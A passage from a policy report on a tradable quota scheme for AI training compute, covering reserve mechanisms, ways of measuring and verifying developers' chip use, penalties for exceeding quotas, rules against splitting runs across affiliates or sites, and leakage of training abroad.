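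At the end of 2024 about 1,148 million allowances were in circulation, and the Commission withheld 275.5 million, or 24 per cent of them (European Commission, 2026). A year later there were about 1,023.5 million (Semenova, *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve*), so the Commission is withholding 190.5 million from September 2026 to August 2027. The surplus had fallen below a key threshold for the first time (Carbon Pulse, *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS*, 2026).

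The Commission also cancels any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million. It had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. In April 2026 it proposed keeping the excess as a buffer instead of cancelling it, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission seeks to reinforce ETS stability with MSR changes* (2026). That would make future shortages easier to manage, but a later government could return the allowances to the market.

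The reserve has helped shrink a very large surplus, but a copy of it would control compute poorly. Suppose A has saved 2,400 allowances and the regulator withholds 24 per cent of that number, or 576, from the next year's supply. Licensees could still use 9,824 allowances under a cap of 8,000. If the regulator cut all quotas in proportion, A would lose only 230 allowances and keep its savings, while the four companies that had saved nothing would lose 346 between them. The European cycle is also slow. It finishes withdrawing a surplus 20 months after the end of the year in which the Commission measured it, and in that time methods that improve threefold a year become about six times as efficient.

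### Relief that does not raise the cap

Regulators use price ceilings because very high prices can force essential services to close. This reason is weaker for compute than for electricity. In 2000 southern California needed its power stations to keep running whatever emissions credits cost, but an AI developer can postpone a training run and keep serving customers with existing models.

The regulator could still ease a shortage with a reserve taken from inside the cap. It would issue 7,600 allowances at the start of the year and hold back 400. It would sell the 400 if the price passed $2 million and cancel them if it did not. Selling them in blocks at rising prices would make the reserve last longer, and a limit on each buyer would stop A from taking it all. Total training could not exceed 8,000 allowances' worth, but the price might go above $2 million once the reserve ran out.

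If the concern is the cost to licensees, the government can give them money instead of compute. It collects more revenue when auction prices are high, and it could return part of that revenue to licensees in fixed shares. The shares must not depend on how many allowances each licensee buys that year, because licensees would then bid more.

A very high price could also trigger a public review, and the cap would stay in force until it ended. RECLAIM's trigger failed partly because officials had to invent a response during the crisis, so the law should set the review's deadline and permitted remedies in advance. The review would need to find out why the price had risen. A shortage caused by a counting error might justify a correction, whereas one caused by a breakthrough in training methods would be a reason to lower the cap.

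## Measuring use and punishing excess

A quota limits training only if the regulator can find out how much compute each licensee used. No single meter can measure this, so the regulator has to combine several kinds of records and look for discrepancies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival governments could check each other's large AI projects and identifies six largely independent methods: security features built into chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each could be enough alone. But a determined government could probably evade the three technical methods until engineers have developed and tested them much further, and nobody knows how reliable the other three would be. A national regulator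 has an easier task, because it can enter buildings, demand documents and prosecute people who lie.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips, and where | What the chips do; smuggled chips | Tracking of some exported chips is beginning |
| Data-centre inventory | Which chips are at a site | What they do; other sites | Companies keep their own |
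| Power and network records | How long chips ran, and roughly what for | The exact number of operations | Ordinary meters exist; tamper-proof ones for this purpose do not |
| Cloud providers' reports | Each customer's chip-hours | Data centres that developers own | Billing records exist |
| Training logs | The size and purpose of each run | Runs the developer leaves out | Exist, but developers write them |
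| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Small, loyal groups | General whistleblower laws exist |

### Counting the chips

A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of each advanced chip from the factory onwards. This would give the regulator an upper limit on how much compute a licensee could have used.

Congress is close to requiring something similar for exports. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced AI chips sold abroad, to stop smugglers from taking them to China. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the tracking requirement from a version that a House committee passed in March. That requirement applies only to chips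 exported to foreign countries or moved within them, so it would not help a regulator count a developer's chips inside the United States.

The chip industry has made conflicting statements about whether tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that some cloud providers outside the United States must use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

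Inspectors would check the registry by counting chips in data centres. The March bill allows "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator who knew the date of an audit could move chips out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. Baker and colleagues suggest also borrowing their practices of checking a building's design for hidden rooms during construction and installing cameras that reveal tampering.

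### Measuring what the chips did

Electricity meters on each server can show how many hours its chips were active. Converting hours into operations is harder, because a chip may run at anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its top speed, depending on the task and the software. Measuring power use narrows the range, but power use also varies with temperature, clock speed and the type of arithmetic. Sensors on individual chips would reduce the error, but the regulator would need millions of them.

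The Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes checking network traffic without letting inspectors read it.

1. Taps copy the data that enter and leave a group of servers, and calculate a hash for each batch. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
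3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching data to sealed computers in its own building.
4. Those computers repeat the calculation and report only whether the work was as declared.

If a fraction f of the records are false, n random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, an inspector needs about 300 checks if 1 per cent of the records are false and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are. Sampling can't find work on chips that have no taps, and Cankaya leaves the problem of finding hidden data centres to others.

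The system exists only as a draft design, although Cankaya thinks engineers could build it mostly from off-the-shelf parts. It also suits inference better than training, which sends far more data between chips. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Measuring inference alone would still help a quota regulator, which could subtract a company's inference from its total chip use.

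Cloud providers could supply much of the same information more simply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can already tell how much compute a customer used, and whether it was for large-scale training or inference, without seeing anything confidential. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify their government before a large run, and cloud providers would check the notification before supplying the chips. But a developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

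A developer's training logs record each model's size, its data and the versions saved during training. An inspector could start from one saved version, rerun a short segment of the training and check whether this produces the next saved version. Baker and colleagues warn that developers might be able to fake results they never computed, so inspectors would need further tests.

### Staff who know what happened

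Large training projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Any of these contributors might notice a run missing from their company's report if they could see it.

Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees confidentially check declarations about their own work. To protect whistleblowers, a company would have to send many employees to the inspectors' office for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. At the same rates, a $4 billion compute fine would earn the whistleblower at least $400 million.

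A company could still restrict a secret run to a few trusted people. That will become easier as AI systems do more of the research.

### Why training can look like inference

Training and inference run on the same chips and consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the model's error, then update the parameters.

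*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested whether these differences show up in a chip's power use. The researchers recorded 930 five-second power traces from an NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised training as inference in four different ways, an improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of them. They measured power from outside the chip because an operator can fake the chip's own readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also warns that current chips provide few readings that an outsider can trust.

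These are good results for one chip in a laboratory, but small errors add up in a data centre. If a classifier mistook 3 per cent of the work on 185,000 customer-service chips for training, it would overcount training by about 70 allowances. Averaging many readings would not help if it always misclassified the same programs.

Under the minimum definition given earlier, much covered compute is physically inference, including the generation of synthetic data. Even a perfect classifier could not separate it from the exempt inference used to serve customers. To do that, the regulator has to find out who received the output and what they did with it.

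Measuring use would be easier if a developer served customers from one group of servers and did its research on another, with a meter and a tap on each. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training. Separation would stop developers from training on chips that customers leave idle at night.

### Reconciling licensee A's year

Suppose the registry shows that A owns 600,000 H100s, and A declares that it used its full quota of 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The regulator can compare this figure with an estimate from other records. Power meters show 450,000 chip-years of activity. A's billing records and network traffic indicate that customer inference used 170,000 to 200,000 chip-years. In training, A's chips probably ran at 35 to 45 per cent of their top speed.

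| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chip-years | 450,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Customer inference (chip-years) | 200,000 | 185,000 | 170,000 |
| Left for covered work (chip-years) | 250,000 | 265,000 | 280,000 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Implied covered compute (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^27 |

A's declaration is plausible, since it is only 3 per cent below the central estimate. But the range is wide enough that A could have used 700 more allowances than it declared without contradicting the records.

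The regulator could open an investigation if a declaration was more than 10 per cent below the central estimate, and presume a breach if it was below the low estimate. If A secretly trained another model with 10^27 FLOP, its meters would show 80,000 more active chip-years, and the low estimate would rise to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, well above the declared figure. To hide the run, A would have to invent customers, tamper with the meters or use unregistered chips. A smaller excess of about 240 allowances would not trigger an investigation, although it is more than half of E's yearly quota.

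The same trigger would sometimes flag honest companies. If A had achieved only 35 per cent utilisation, it would correctly declare 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 12 per cent below the central estimate. It could clear itself by showing its logs, and it would have a strong reason to do so if the regulator assumed 60 per cent utilisation unless the licensee proved otherwise, as suggested earlier. Without proof, A would owe almost 5,000 allowances.

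A run of 10^27 FLOP takes three months on 320,000 H100s, so the regulator should reconcile the records monthly. More frequent checks also mean more false alarms. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, monthly checks on five honest licensees would produce an average of three false alarms a year. A commenter on Cankaya's draft warns that inspectors could learn to ignore such alarms, allowing a cheat to hide among them.

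Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The regulator would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more confidential information. In an extreme case, it could order the company to switch off some of its chips until the regulator had an answer.

### How fishing companies hide their catch

Most fishing regulators count fish when boats land them. A crew that has used up its cod quota may therefore throw extra cod overboard, usually dead, and keep fishing for other species. The EU phased in a ban on discarding between 2015 and 2019, but few boats carried observers or cameras, and illegal discarding continued. Training logs would similarly miss failed runs if they listed only the models a developer kept, but power meters would at least record the electricity those runs used.

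Crews also behave differently when someone is watching. In New England, trips with observers on board differed from other trips in length, catch and revenue, so they were a poor guide to the whole fleet's catch. British Columbia addresses this by using cameras on every trip its hook-and-line groundfish boats make. Reviewers compare a random tenth of the footage with the skipper's log, and a skipper whose log is badly wrong may have to pay for a review of all the footage. A compute regulator could also record everything and choose later what to examine.

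Matching records are weak evidence if one person controls them all. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of New England's largest fishing fleets, pleaded guilty in 2017 to falsely reporting about 355 tonnes of fish. His boats recorded cod and other species with tight quotas as haddock, which had a large quota. Regulators compared skippers' reports with those of the dealers who bought the fish, but Rafael owned the dealer too, so the false figures matched. He exposed the scheme by describing it to undercover tax agents posing as buyers for his business.

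A developer that owns its data centres is in much the same position as Rafael, so the regulator needs some figures from outsiders, such as the chipmaker's sales records and the electricity company's bills.

### How large a penalty must be

Let p be the probability of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from a breach. A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > G, or F > G/p

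With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed four times the gain.

Suppose A is considering an extra run of 10^27 FLOP. It needs about 700 million chip-hours, which cost $1.4 billion at the assumed price of $2 each, or $2.1 billion at $3. At the lower price, if A expects the model to earn $2.4 billion, it gains $1 billion by breaking the rules. The 1,000 missing allowances would also have cost $1 billion, at $1 million each. The penalty must then exceed $4 billion.

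The fine of $1 million a day in the discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act would total only $365 million in a year, which would not deter A even if detection were certain. If the fine were as large relative to the allowance price as the sulphur fine was in 1997, it would be about $20 billion, enough to deter any breach worth less than $5 billion.

Perhaps no fine would deter a company that expects a decisive lead over its rivals. If A valued the lead at $100 billion, the fine would have to exceed $400 billion if the chance of detection were 25 per cent, or $111 billion if it were 90 per cent. A court cannot collect more than a company owns. A might also expect the lead to make it so important that no government would dare to punish it.

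### Taking away compute instead of money

Deducting allowances from the next year's quota directly reduces the advantage gained by exceeding this year's. But if the regulator deducts one allowance for each one A is short and detects a quarter of breaches, A loses an average of 250 allowances for every 1,000 it uses beyond its quota. To make the expected loss equal the excess, the regulator would have to deduct 4,000 when it detects a breach of that size, which is more than A's yearly quota. Better methods will make next year's allowances more valuable, so the deduction is harsher than these figures show, but A would still get its model a year early.

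Suspending A's licence would stop its training at once. A would lose about 267 allowances for each month of suspension, provided that the regulator cancelled them instead of letting A use them later. The regulator should also forbid A from releasing the illegally trained model or using it for research, since otherwise A would keep its lead during the suspension.

Suspension can hurt people who did nothing wrong. After Rafael's conviction, the US government stopped his fishing cooperative from operating, which put crews out of work. With an AI developer, the greater danger is that the government would hesitate to suspend a national champion, so the law should set in advance how long a suspension lasts, based on how far the developer exceeded its quota.

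Personal penalties affect people whom a fine on their company does not. Rafael was sentenced to almost four years in prison, and in 2019 he agreed to pay $3 million and leave the industry permanently. The law could require executives to sign each compute declaration and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false one. It should be much more lenient with companies that report their own excess, because otherwise they would have little reason to admit mistakes.

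### Surveillance and trade secrets

Inspectors could learn a developer's training methods, copy its models or read its customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues warn that unlimited verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would apply it only to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exempt universities and small companies. Governments also have secrets to protect, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal something of strategic value.

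In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave the developer's building. At least three sets of sealed computers check each sample, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and they release a result only if all their results match. The developer can see everything that goes out. A machine rigged to make errors could still leak a little information through them, so the parties would agree in advance how many errors to tolerate.

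Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, is another safeguard. It lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But the UN board doubts that it would withstand a hostile government, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology in 2024. Experts consulted by the board disagree widely about building hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

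To protect customers, developers could store only a random sample of conversations and delete it after a few days. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month costs about 0.01 per cent as much as processing it with a large model, so the cost of storage does not justify skipping the checks.

Cankaya doubts that figures for total compute use would be enough to expose secret training by a government. But a national regulator could start with chip counts, electricity use and billing totals, and ask for code or training data only if those figures were inconsistent.

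## Stopping licensees from splitting runs to escape the limit

A licensee could appear to stay within its limit by dividing a training run into stages or component models, placing work with an affiliate, or spreading the run over several sites. These arrangements also have ordinary commercial uses, so the law has to define which computation is added together without treating every partnership as fraud.

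Splitting a run does little to evade an annual quota, because the quota counts all of a developer's training compute, whichever model it is used for. Splitting helps only against rules that depend on the size of a single model or experiment, such as the licensing threshold and the per-run ceiling. A developer can evade the quota more easily by moving work to another company.

### Training divided into stages or parts

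The regulator's separate total for each model already covers training in stages. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a threshold instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become a distinct covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have counted as a derivative of the original. Such a threshold must apply to the combined compute of all fine-tuning, or several small rounds could each fall below it.

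Component models are harder to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A rule could treat models as one system if a developer merges their parameters or trains them to work together. It should not cover models that merely exchange text through a public interface, because much ordinary software would then count as a single system.

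American bank regulators face a similar problem with cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits instead. Banks must therefore add together all the transactions they know one person has made in a day, whatever the reason for them. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew that splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement within months.

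Enforcement also hurt innocent people. The tax authorities seized money from small businesses whose deposits were often just under $10,000, and a Treasury inspector general reported in 2017 that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten sampled cases. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. A compute law should likewise add up related training automatically, but punish a developer only if it split the work to avoid a limit.

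### Work placed with affiliates

Suppose a licensee, A, finances an unlicensed start-up that trains a model for A's use. If the law attributes training only to the company named on the chip contract, none of this training counts against A's quota. The law therefore has to define when one company's training counts as another's.

Spanish owners registered fishing boats in Britain through British companies so that they could fish from Britain's share of the European catch, a practice that became known as quota-hopping. Britain tried to stop it with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which required the boats to be managed from Britain and at least 75 per cent owned by British people who lived there. About 95 boats lost their right to fish under the British flag, and a company called Factortame sued with other owners.

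In 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that the nationality and residence conditions broke European law, because citizens of any member state had the right to set up a business in another. But it allowed Britain to require that owners manage the boats and direct their operations from within the country. Britain eventually paid the owners about £55 million. From 1999 its licences required boats to have an economic link with Britain, which an owner could show, for example, by landing at least half of a boat's quota catch in British ports or hiring at least half of its crew from British coastal areas.

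The conditions that survived concerned what the owners did with their boats. A compute law that attributed training according to who directed it and who received the model would be harder to avoid than one based on nationality or place of registration, because a company can register a subsidiary almost anywhere. It would also be less likely to conflict with trade and investment treaties.

Competition and banking law both have tests for who controls a company. Under EU merger law, one company controls another if it can exercise decisive influence over it. A minority shareholder can have such influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Britain can investigate at a lower threshold, called material influence. American banking law treats a company with 25 per cent of another's votes as controlling it, and lets the regulator find control below that level.

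Whether a quota law treats AI partners as one developer can depend on whether its test is material influence or control. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not have de facto control of it. The authority took into account how far OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. The two companies would therefore have been one developer under a material influence test and two under a control test. A few months earlier, the authority had found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic, despite Google's large investment.

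When both companies are licensees with quotas based on past use, treating them as one changes little, because their quotas add up. It matters much more when one company has no licence, or when every licensee gets an equal share, because a company could then get a larger quota by counting as two.

Competition law tests who controls a company's commercial policy in general, but a quota regulator needs to know only who controls its training. The main test could therefore be whether one company has decisive influence over another's training plans. Two warning signs would be that one company pays for most of another's training, or that it receives model weights (the trained parameters) that the public cannot get on the same terms.

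### One run spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of distributed training, which have very different costs. In one, a large company links its own data centres. In the other, many participants pool their computers over the internet, without central control.

Companies already commonly link their own sites. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that a company could divide a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, six times the entire example cap, among 23 sites linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Training would take at most 5 per cent longer, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to construction costs.

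Companies train single models across several sites because they cannot get enough electricity, cooling or space in one place. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all developing networks to link such sites. A rule that counted compute by building would therefore fail even if nobody meant to evade it. If A trained one model with 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP split equally across ten sites, each site would use only 3.2 × 10^26, well below a per-run ceiling of 10^27.

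Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest models took. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest such run so far, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of one allowance. At least 70 participants contributed, an average of 17 at a time, and each needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips.

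| Run | Where it ran | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's calculated example | 23 linked data centres | 5 × 10^28 | At most 5% more training time |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at once, over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 5.5% of the time spent communicating |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 participants at once, over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | About 18% of the time spent communicating |

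Splitting a run slows training and may also make the model learn less from each operation, because participants on slow connections train separately for a while before they combine their results. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre. Under a quota, a model that took 1,000 allowances to train in one place would take about 1,500 with eight loosely connected groups.

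Newer methods may reduce the loss. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, describes training with eight groups of chips that work at their own pace and send updates to a central program, which does not wait for slow or broken groups. Models with up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on tests as conventionally trained models. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent under a conventional method. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over fairly ordinary connections. These models are small, so the results don't show that the method works equally well at the frontier. If it does, companies will have another good reason to divide their runs.

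The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If internet runs kept growing at that rate, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass a licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a year. Epoch AI doubts that networks of this kind will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, but warns that they limit what any rule based on large data centres can achieve.

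An open network still has organisers the law could hold responsible. In the Covenant run, anyone could offer computing power, but a validator scored the contributions and chose which went into the model. The organisers also chose the model's design and training data. The law could require organisers to hold a licence once their network's model passed the threshold, and could count the compute supplied by any participating licensee against that licensee's quota.

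### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Officials would then not need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that probably fell below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, matched the company's larger o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

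They acknowledge that a developer might spread its spending over several companies to stay below the trigger, but point out that American law already handles similar problems in other areas. Courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts, labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They expect evasion attempts to be obvious because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

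Their argument is convincing for the quota itself, which limits what a company does in a year, but less so for licensing. At the rental price of $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, $1 billion buys about 710 allowances' worth of compute. A company just below the trigger could therefore train a model with 7 × 10^26 FLOP, seventy times a threshold of 10^25, without a licence. Licensee E, with about $700 million of training compute, might not need one either. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers that combine spending with model size. A quota law should require a licence if a developer exceeds either limit.

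Evasion would be obvious if a developer just renamed a subsidiary, but partnerships are harder to judge. Britain's competition authority took about fifteen months to decide how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI, which is longer than a compliance year. Courts are also reluctant to hold owners responsible for their companies, and usually do so only after something has gone wrong. The law should therefore state in advance which facts will cause two companies to be treated as one developer unless they prove otherwise.

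### A draft aggregation rule

1. A licensee must surrender allowances for all covered compute that any company in its group performs or commissions, at any site.
2. Two companies belong to the same group if one can direct or veto the other's training plans. The regulator presumes this if one holds at least 25 per cent of the other's votes, provides more than half of the money or chips for its training, or receives model weights that the other does not offer to the public on the same terms. Either company may disprove the presumption.
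3. If several groups share a company or a training project, they divide its compute in proportion to the money and chips each contributed. Each operation counts once.
4. For the licensing threshold and the per-run ceiling, the regulator adds up all the training that contributed to a system, whoever performed it and in whatever year, and counts shared stages once. Models form one system if a developer merges their parameters or trains them to work together.
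5. If companies divide work mainly to reduce a total under this rule, the regulator may treat the work as undivided and penalise them.

Covered compute has the same meaning as earlier. The fourth clause would need a starting date, because few developers have complete records of the training behind older models.

### Three test cases

C and D set up a joint venture, each paying half the costs, to train a model with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Each can veto the venture's plans, so it belongs to both groups. The training requires 1,200 allowances, which are divided by share of costs, so each partner owes 600. Charging both in full would count the training twice. The partners cannot choose the split themselves, because D could then use its spare allowances to cover training that C had paid for. If the scheme forbade trade, that would be a hidden sale. The 10^27 FLOP ceiling applies to the model's total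 rather than to each partner's share of 6 × 10^26, so the venture must make the model smaller.

In the second case, B trains four specialist models separately, each with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and wants to merge them. It owes 1,600 allowances whether or not it merges them. The merged system would have a total of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so B may keep the four models but not combine them. B could combine them if it had instead trained a common base with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then given each specialist another 1 × 10^26. Each specialist would still have a total of 4 × 10^26, but the merged system would have only 7 × 10^26, because the base counts once.

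The rule is probably too strict when the models have no common base, because models trained separately and combined only at the end are likely to be weaker than one model trained with the same total compute. But nobody has a reliable formula for how much weaker, and counting their compute at a discount would encourage developers to split their runs.

In the third case, an outsider has published an open model trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and E fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^25. E owes only 50 allowances for a system with a total of 8.5 × 10^26, but it neither paid for nor directed the original training, and everyone else can use the same model. If E used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for fine-tuning, the system's total would exceed the ceiling. If A had paid for most of the outsider's training, the regulator would presume that the outsider belonged to A's group and charge A 800 allowances, even though the model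 was public.

| Case | Allowances owed | System total (FLOP) | Within a ceiling of 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | C 600, D 600 | 1.2 × 10^27 | No |
| Merger of four separate models | B 1,600 | 1.6 × 10^27 | No |
| Merger of four models with a common base | B 700 | 7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning an independent open model | E 50 | 8.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning an open model that A financed | E 50, A 800 | 8.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

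### Innocent collaboration

As drafted, the rule would also cover harmless arrangements. Suppose A lends a university all the chips for a medical model that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would presume that the project belonged to A's group and charge A 20 allowances, worth $20 million at the assumed price of $1 million each. A would probably stop lending chips. The law could exempt compute that a licensee gives to independent projects, up to 1 per cent of its quota, if the licensee gets no special access to the results. A could then give away 32 allowances' worth of compute a year, and total training could exceed the cap by at most 80 allowances' worth.

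Cloud companies would have a bigger problem. If E rented all its chips from A, the second clause would put E in A's group, even if the two were competitors. Renting out chips at the market price should therefore not count as providing them, but a large discount should count as financing, since it can give the supplier as much influence as a cash investment.

The test for shared weights would catch outside safety evaluators, who may need a model's weights before its release. They should be exempt if they use the weights only for testing. Investors with 25 per cent of a start-up's votes but no say in its training could disprove the presumption, but they would have to pay lawyers to do it. This would burden small companies most, because they depend more on outside money and borrowed chips than A or B does.

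The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by giving binding answers before a project begins, perhaps within 30 days. A company that had truthfully disclosed an arrangement would owe allowances, but no fine, if a later review found that the compute was its own. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes a suggestion that regulators also monitor compute use below the legal thresholds to find patterns of splitting or outsourcing. Cloud providers could report groups of customers who appeared to be working on the same model, as banks report suspicious deposits. These reports should lead to questions, not automatic penalties, since two customers may share code, data or an office for good reasons.

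## Keeping training from moving outside the regime

A compute cap binds only the developers the law covers. If some of the training they give up takes place elsewhere, the cap reduces total training by less than it reduces theirs, and the most capable models may come from companies with weaker safeguards. Economists call this problem leakage.

### How much of the cut reappears outside

The leakage rate compares two changes that the cap causes:

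leakage rate = rise in training outside / cut in training inside

In the running example, the five licensees give up 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If developers outside the regime use 0.6 × 10^27 FLOP more for training because of the cap, the leakage rate is 30 per cent, and the world total falls by 1.4 × 10^27.

Leakage is hard to measure because it is hard to know how much outsiders would have trained anyway. Suppose they used 2 × 10^27 FLOP last year and, with 4.1-fold growth, would have used 8.2 × 10^27 this year. If leakage raises this to 8.8 × 10^27, a 10 per cent forecast error would be larger than the leakage. A regulator would learn more from tracing chip shipments, large cloud contracts and surrendered licences than from comparing totals.

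Leakage can happen in four ways:

- A licensee gives up its licence and moves the whole company abroad. Moving only its data centres would not help, because the quota covers its training at any site, including through affiliates.
- An outside rival trains more, to win customers whom the licensees can no longer serve as well.
- Chips and staff move. The example cap frees about 160,000 H100s. Many would serve customers, but chipmakers might sell others abroad, and researchers might follow them.
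- Outsiders catch up because the licensees have slowed down. They need not do any extra training for this, so the leakage rate misses it.

A low leakage rate can still defeat the purpose of a cap if the compute that moves goes into one large run. Suppose licensees may not exceed 10^27 FLOP per run, and an outside company was already planning a run of 9 × 10^26. If a tenth of the licensees' cut leaks to that company, it can train a model with 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any licensee may use. The same leaked compute spread over twenty small models would not advance the frontier.

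### What carbon markets have measured

Economic models predicted moderate leakage from carbon limits. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies found an average rate of 14 per cent, or 6 per cent if the regulated countries also charged for the carbon in imports. Studies of what happened in Europe have found less. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence in manufacturing trade that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. But allowances were cheap for much of the period and most manufacturers received them free, so a strict cap might have caused leakage.

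Electricity is easier to move across borders than steel. After the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative began, coal plants in its member states generated less and gas plants in nearby states generated more. Fell and Maniloff (2018) estimate that higher emissions outside the member states offset about half of the cut inside them. Compute is more like electricity, because a developer can rent chips in another country and send the finished model anywhere at almost no cost.

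Europe's main defence has been free allowances, which weaken a steelmaker's reason to leave by lowering its costs. They would do much less to keep licensee A, which wants to leave because the cap stops it from doing 800 allowances' worth of training, and getting its allowances free would not give it that compute. If trade were legal, A could sell its free allowances and use the money to train abroad, so the regulator would have to cancel the quota of any company that left.

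### National chip caps in the AI Diffusion Framework

The closest precedent for national limits on compute is an American export rule that the government never enforced. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The framework argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyber attacks and mass surveillance.

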